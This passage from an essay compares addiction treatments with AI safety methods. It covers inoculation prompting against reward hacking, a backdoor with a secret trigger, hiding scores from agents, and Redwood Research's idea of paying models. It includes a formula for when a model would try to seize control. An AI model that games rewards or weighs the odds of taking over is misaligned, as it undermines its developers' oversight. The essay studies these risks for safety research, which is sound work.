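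Inoculation helps prevent training on one bad habit from changing a model's other commitments. It doesn't remove the habit, so a model trained to cheat with permission may still cheat when cheating is rewarded. Some prompts could also bring back the wider misbehaviour in Tan and colleagues' models. They trained these models only on written examples, but they cite work by Azarbal and colleagues in which a similar method reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

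The method's resemblance to Marlatt's treatment adds little. The method also worked on the habit of answering in Spanish, which would not give a model a negative self-image. And therapists don't normally tell patients in advance that they are supposed to drink.

### Hiding the score

Counsellors often advise people who have stopped drinking to avoid their old bars. Developers can similarly keep scores, payoffs and details of the grader out of an agent's view. Che and Wu's models went back to choosing safe actions when the payoff dashboard was hidden. Hiding the dashboard can help an agent keep a commitment whether it acts on impulse or weighs its options.

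But hiding the score doesn't undo what the agent has learned. If evaluators always hide it, they may approve a model that will misbehave as soon as it finds something else that works as a score, such as an account balance or a set of tests. A capable model may also guess what a grader rewards without seeing any score. Evaluators should test the model with the score visible and with it hidden.

Another treatment, cue exposure, shows people the cues for a drug without giving them the drug, in the hope that craving will fade. The counterpart for a learned agent would be to keep the dashboard visible in training but reward the honest action whatever the dashboard showed. Cynthia Conklin and Stephen Tiffany reviewed cue-exposure treatments in 2002 and found no consistent evidence that they worked. They noted that a response that has faded in a clinic can return in another setting. The comparison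 is more useful here than for most safeguards because it suggests training the agent with many kinds of display and testing it with new ones.

Developers may not know every cue in advance. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appeared in the user's message. The trigger later had much less effect if an instruction during training had said that the model was evil only when it saw "an unusual token". The researchers didn't have to name the trigger in the instruction, but they had to suspect that one existed.

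Warnings seem to work less well than removing a temptation. Giné and colleagues gave another group of smokers pocket-sized cards with pictures of harms such as a blackened lung, and found no significant effect on quitting. A year later, only about one in twenty still used the cards to resist cravings. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a written instruction not to cheat, which has had mixed results.

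### Supplying a safer reward

Methadone is a long-acting opioid that prevents withdrawal and reduces craving for heroin, usually without producing much of a high. In 2017 Luis Sordo and colleagues combined studies of more than 120,000 people treated with it. About 11 in every 1,000 died per year while in treatment, compared with 36 after leaving. Some of this gap may exist because people who leave treatment differ from those who stay.

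Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes something similar for AI systems, although its main comparison is with hunger. Almost anyone might steal to eat, so a society is safer if people can get food honestly. Likewise, if a model wants high scores, developers could give it a high score on every task unless they caught it undermining their control. If it wanted the score to affect its training, they could calculate the resulting update but not use the updated model.

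To decide how much to offer, developers would look for a payment that the model valued about as much as a 99 per cent chance of the cheap thing it wanted most. Suppose the model has no other unintended preferences. It should then try to seize control only if its chance of success is greater than

0.99 × its confidence that the developers will keep paying

Its chance of success has to exceed about 89 per cent if it is 90 per cent confident, but only about 50 per cent if it is 50 per cent confident.

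The payment is meant to keep the desire for a high score from outweighing the model's commitments. It could also improve work that people can't easily check, such as safety research, because the model would no longer have to impress a grader to get what it wants. Redwood Research raises several objections to its own proposal:

- The model may also have ambitious goals that no cheap payment can satisfy. Satisfying its other preferences would leave it freer to pursue those.
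- It may become lazy, for instance by giving up after its code fails the tests. Further training might restore its effort but also cause "hedonic adaptation", so that the payment no longer satisfied it.
- It may not believe the developers' promises, since they can influence so much of what it believes.
- If it stops misbehaving, developers lose natural examples of misbehaviour that could warn them of danger and help them develop safety methods.

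Developers also have to find out what the model prefers. When Redwood offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of payments in two trials, it generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one trial it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity.

Another problem is that some wants may never be satisfied, as experiments on brain stimulation suggest. One of Olds's rats, with a septal electrode, pressed the lever no more in a day than in an hour, while another, with a hypothalamic electrode, kept pressing for more than a day. Redwood's plan would suit a model like the first rat but might fail with one like the second.

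Nobody has shown which kind of rat a reward-seeking model resembles. Models reportedly became easier to bribe with euphoric images after seeing some, but that evidence is weak. Researchers could reward a model on many tasks in a row and measure whether it became less willing to break a rule for extra reward. I think this test is the most useful thing the comparison with addiction adds to Redwood's proposal.

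### Making repetition less rewarding

Contingency management makes abstinence more rewarding. Designers could instead make repeating a behaviour less rewarding, so that an agent has a reason to stop. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to set limits on repetition based on hormesis, a pattern in which a small dose is beneficial and a large dose is harmful.

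Their main example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system that turns everything into paperclips because it always values one more. Suppose instead that n paperclips have a total value of

5n − n² / 2

The total rises to 12.5 at five paperclips, falls to zero at ten, and is −100 at twenty. An agent that follows this formula should stop at five. Henry and colleagues add that the best number can rise as more time passes between repetitions, just as a person who has eaten enough pizza will want more later.

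One proposed safeguard uses opponent-process theory, in which each pleasant reaction produces a slower unpleasant one. If an agent repeats a behaviour quickly, the unpleasant reactions add up. The agent would keep a database of estimates for different behaviours and use it to calculate how often it could safely repeat each one. For a new behaviour, it would adapt the estimates for similar behaviours, or ask a person if it found none.

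This could keep many small rewards from outweighing a commitment. It wouldn't help when a single act does the damage, such as skipping one safety check. Henry and colleagues allow for behaviours that are harmful from the start, but an agent can follow a simple ban on those without modelling opponent processes. An agent that wants exactly five paperclips might also use enormous resources to make sure it has five.

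Opponent processes are a strange choice for a safeguard because they are thought to help cause addiction in people. The worse a drug user feels between doses, the more relief the next dose brings. An agent that only consults a calculation of the opponent process doesn't have this problem. But if designers made the unpleasant reaction part of the reward, an agent that looked only one step ahead would repeat the behaviour to relieve it. Unless the timing of repetitions matters, designers would do better to use diminishing returns or a cap, neither of which requires a theory of addiction.
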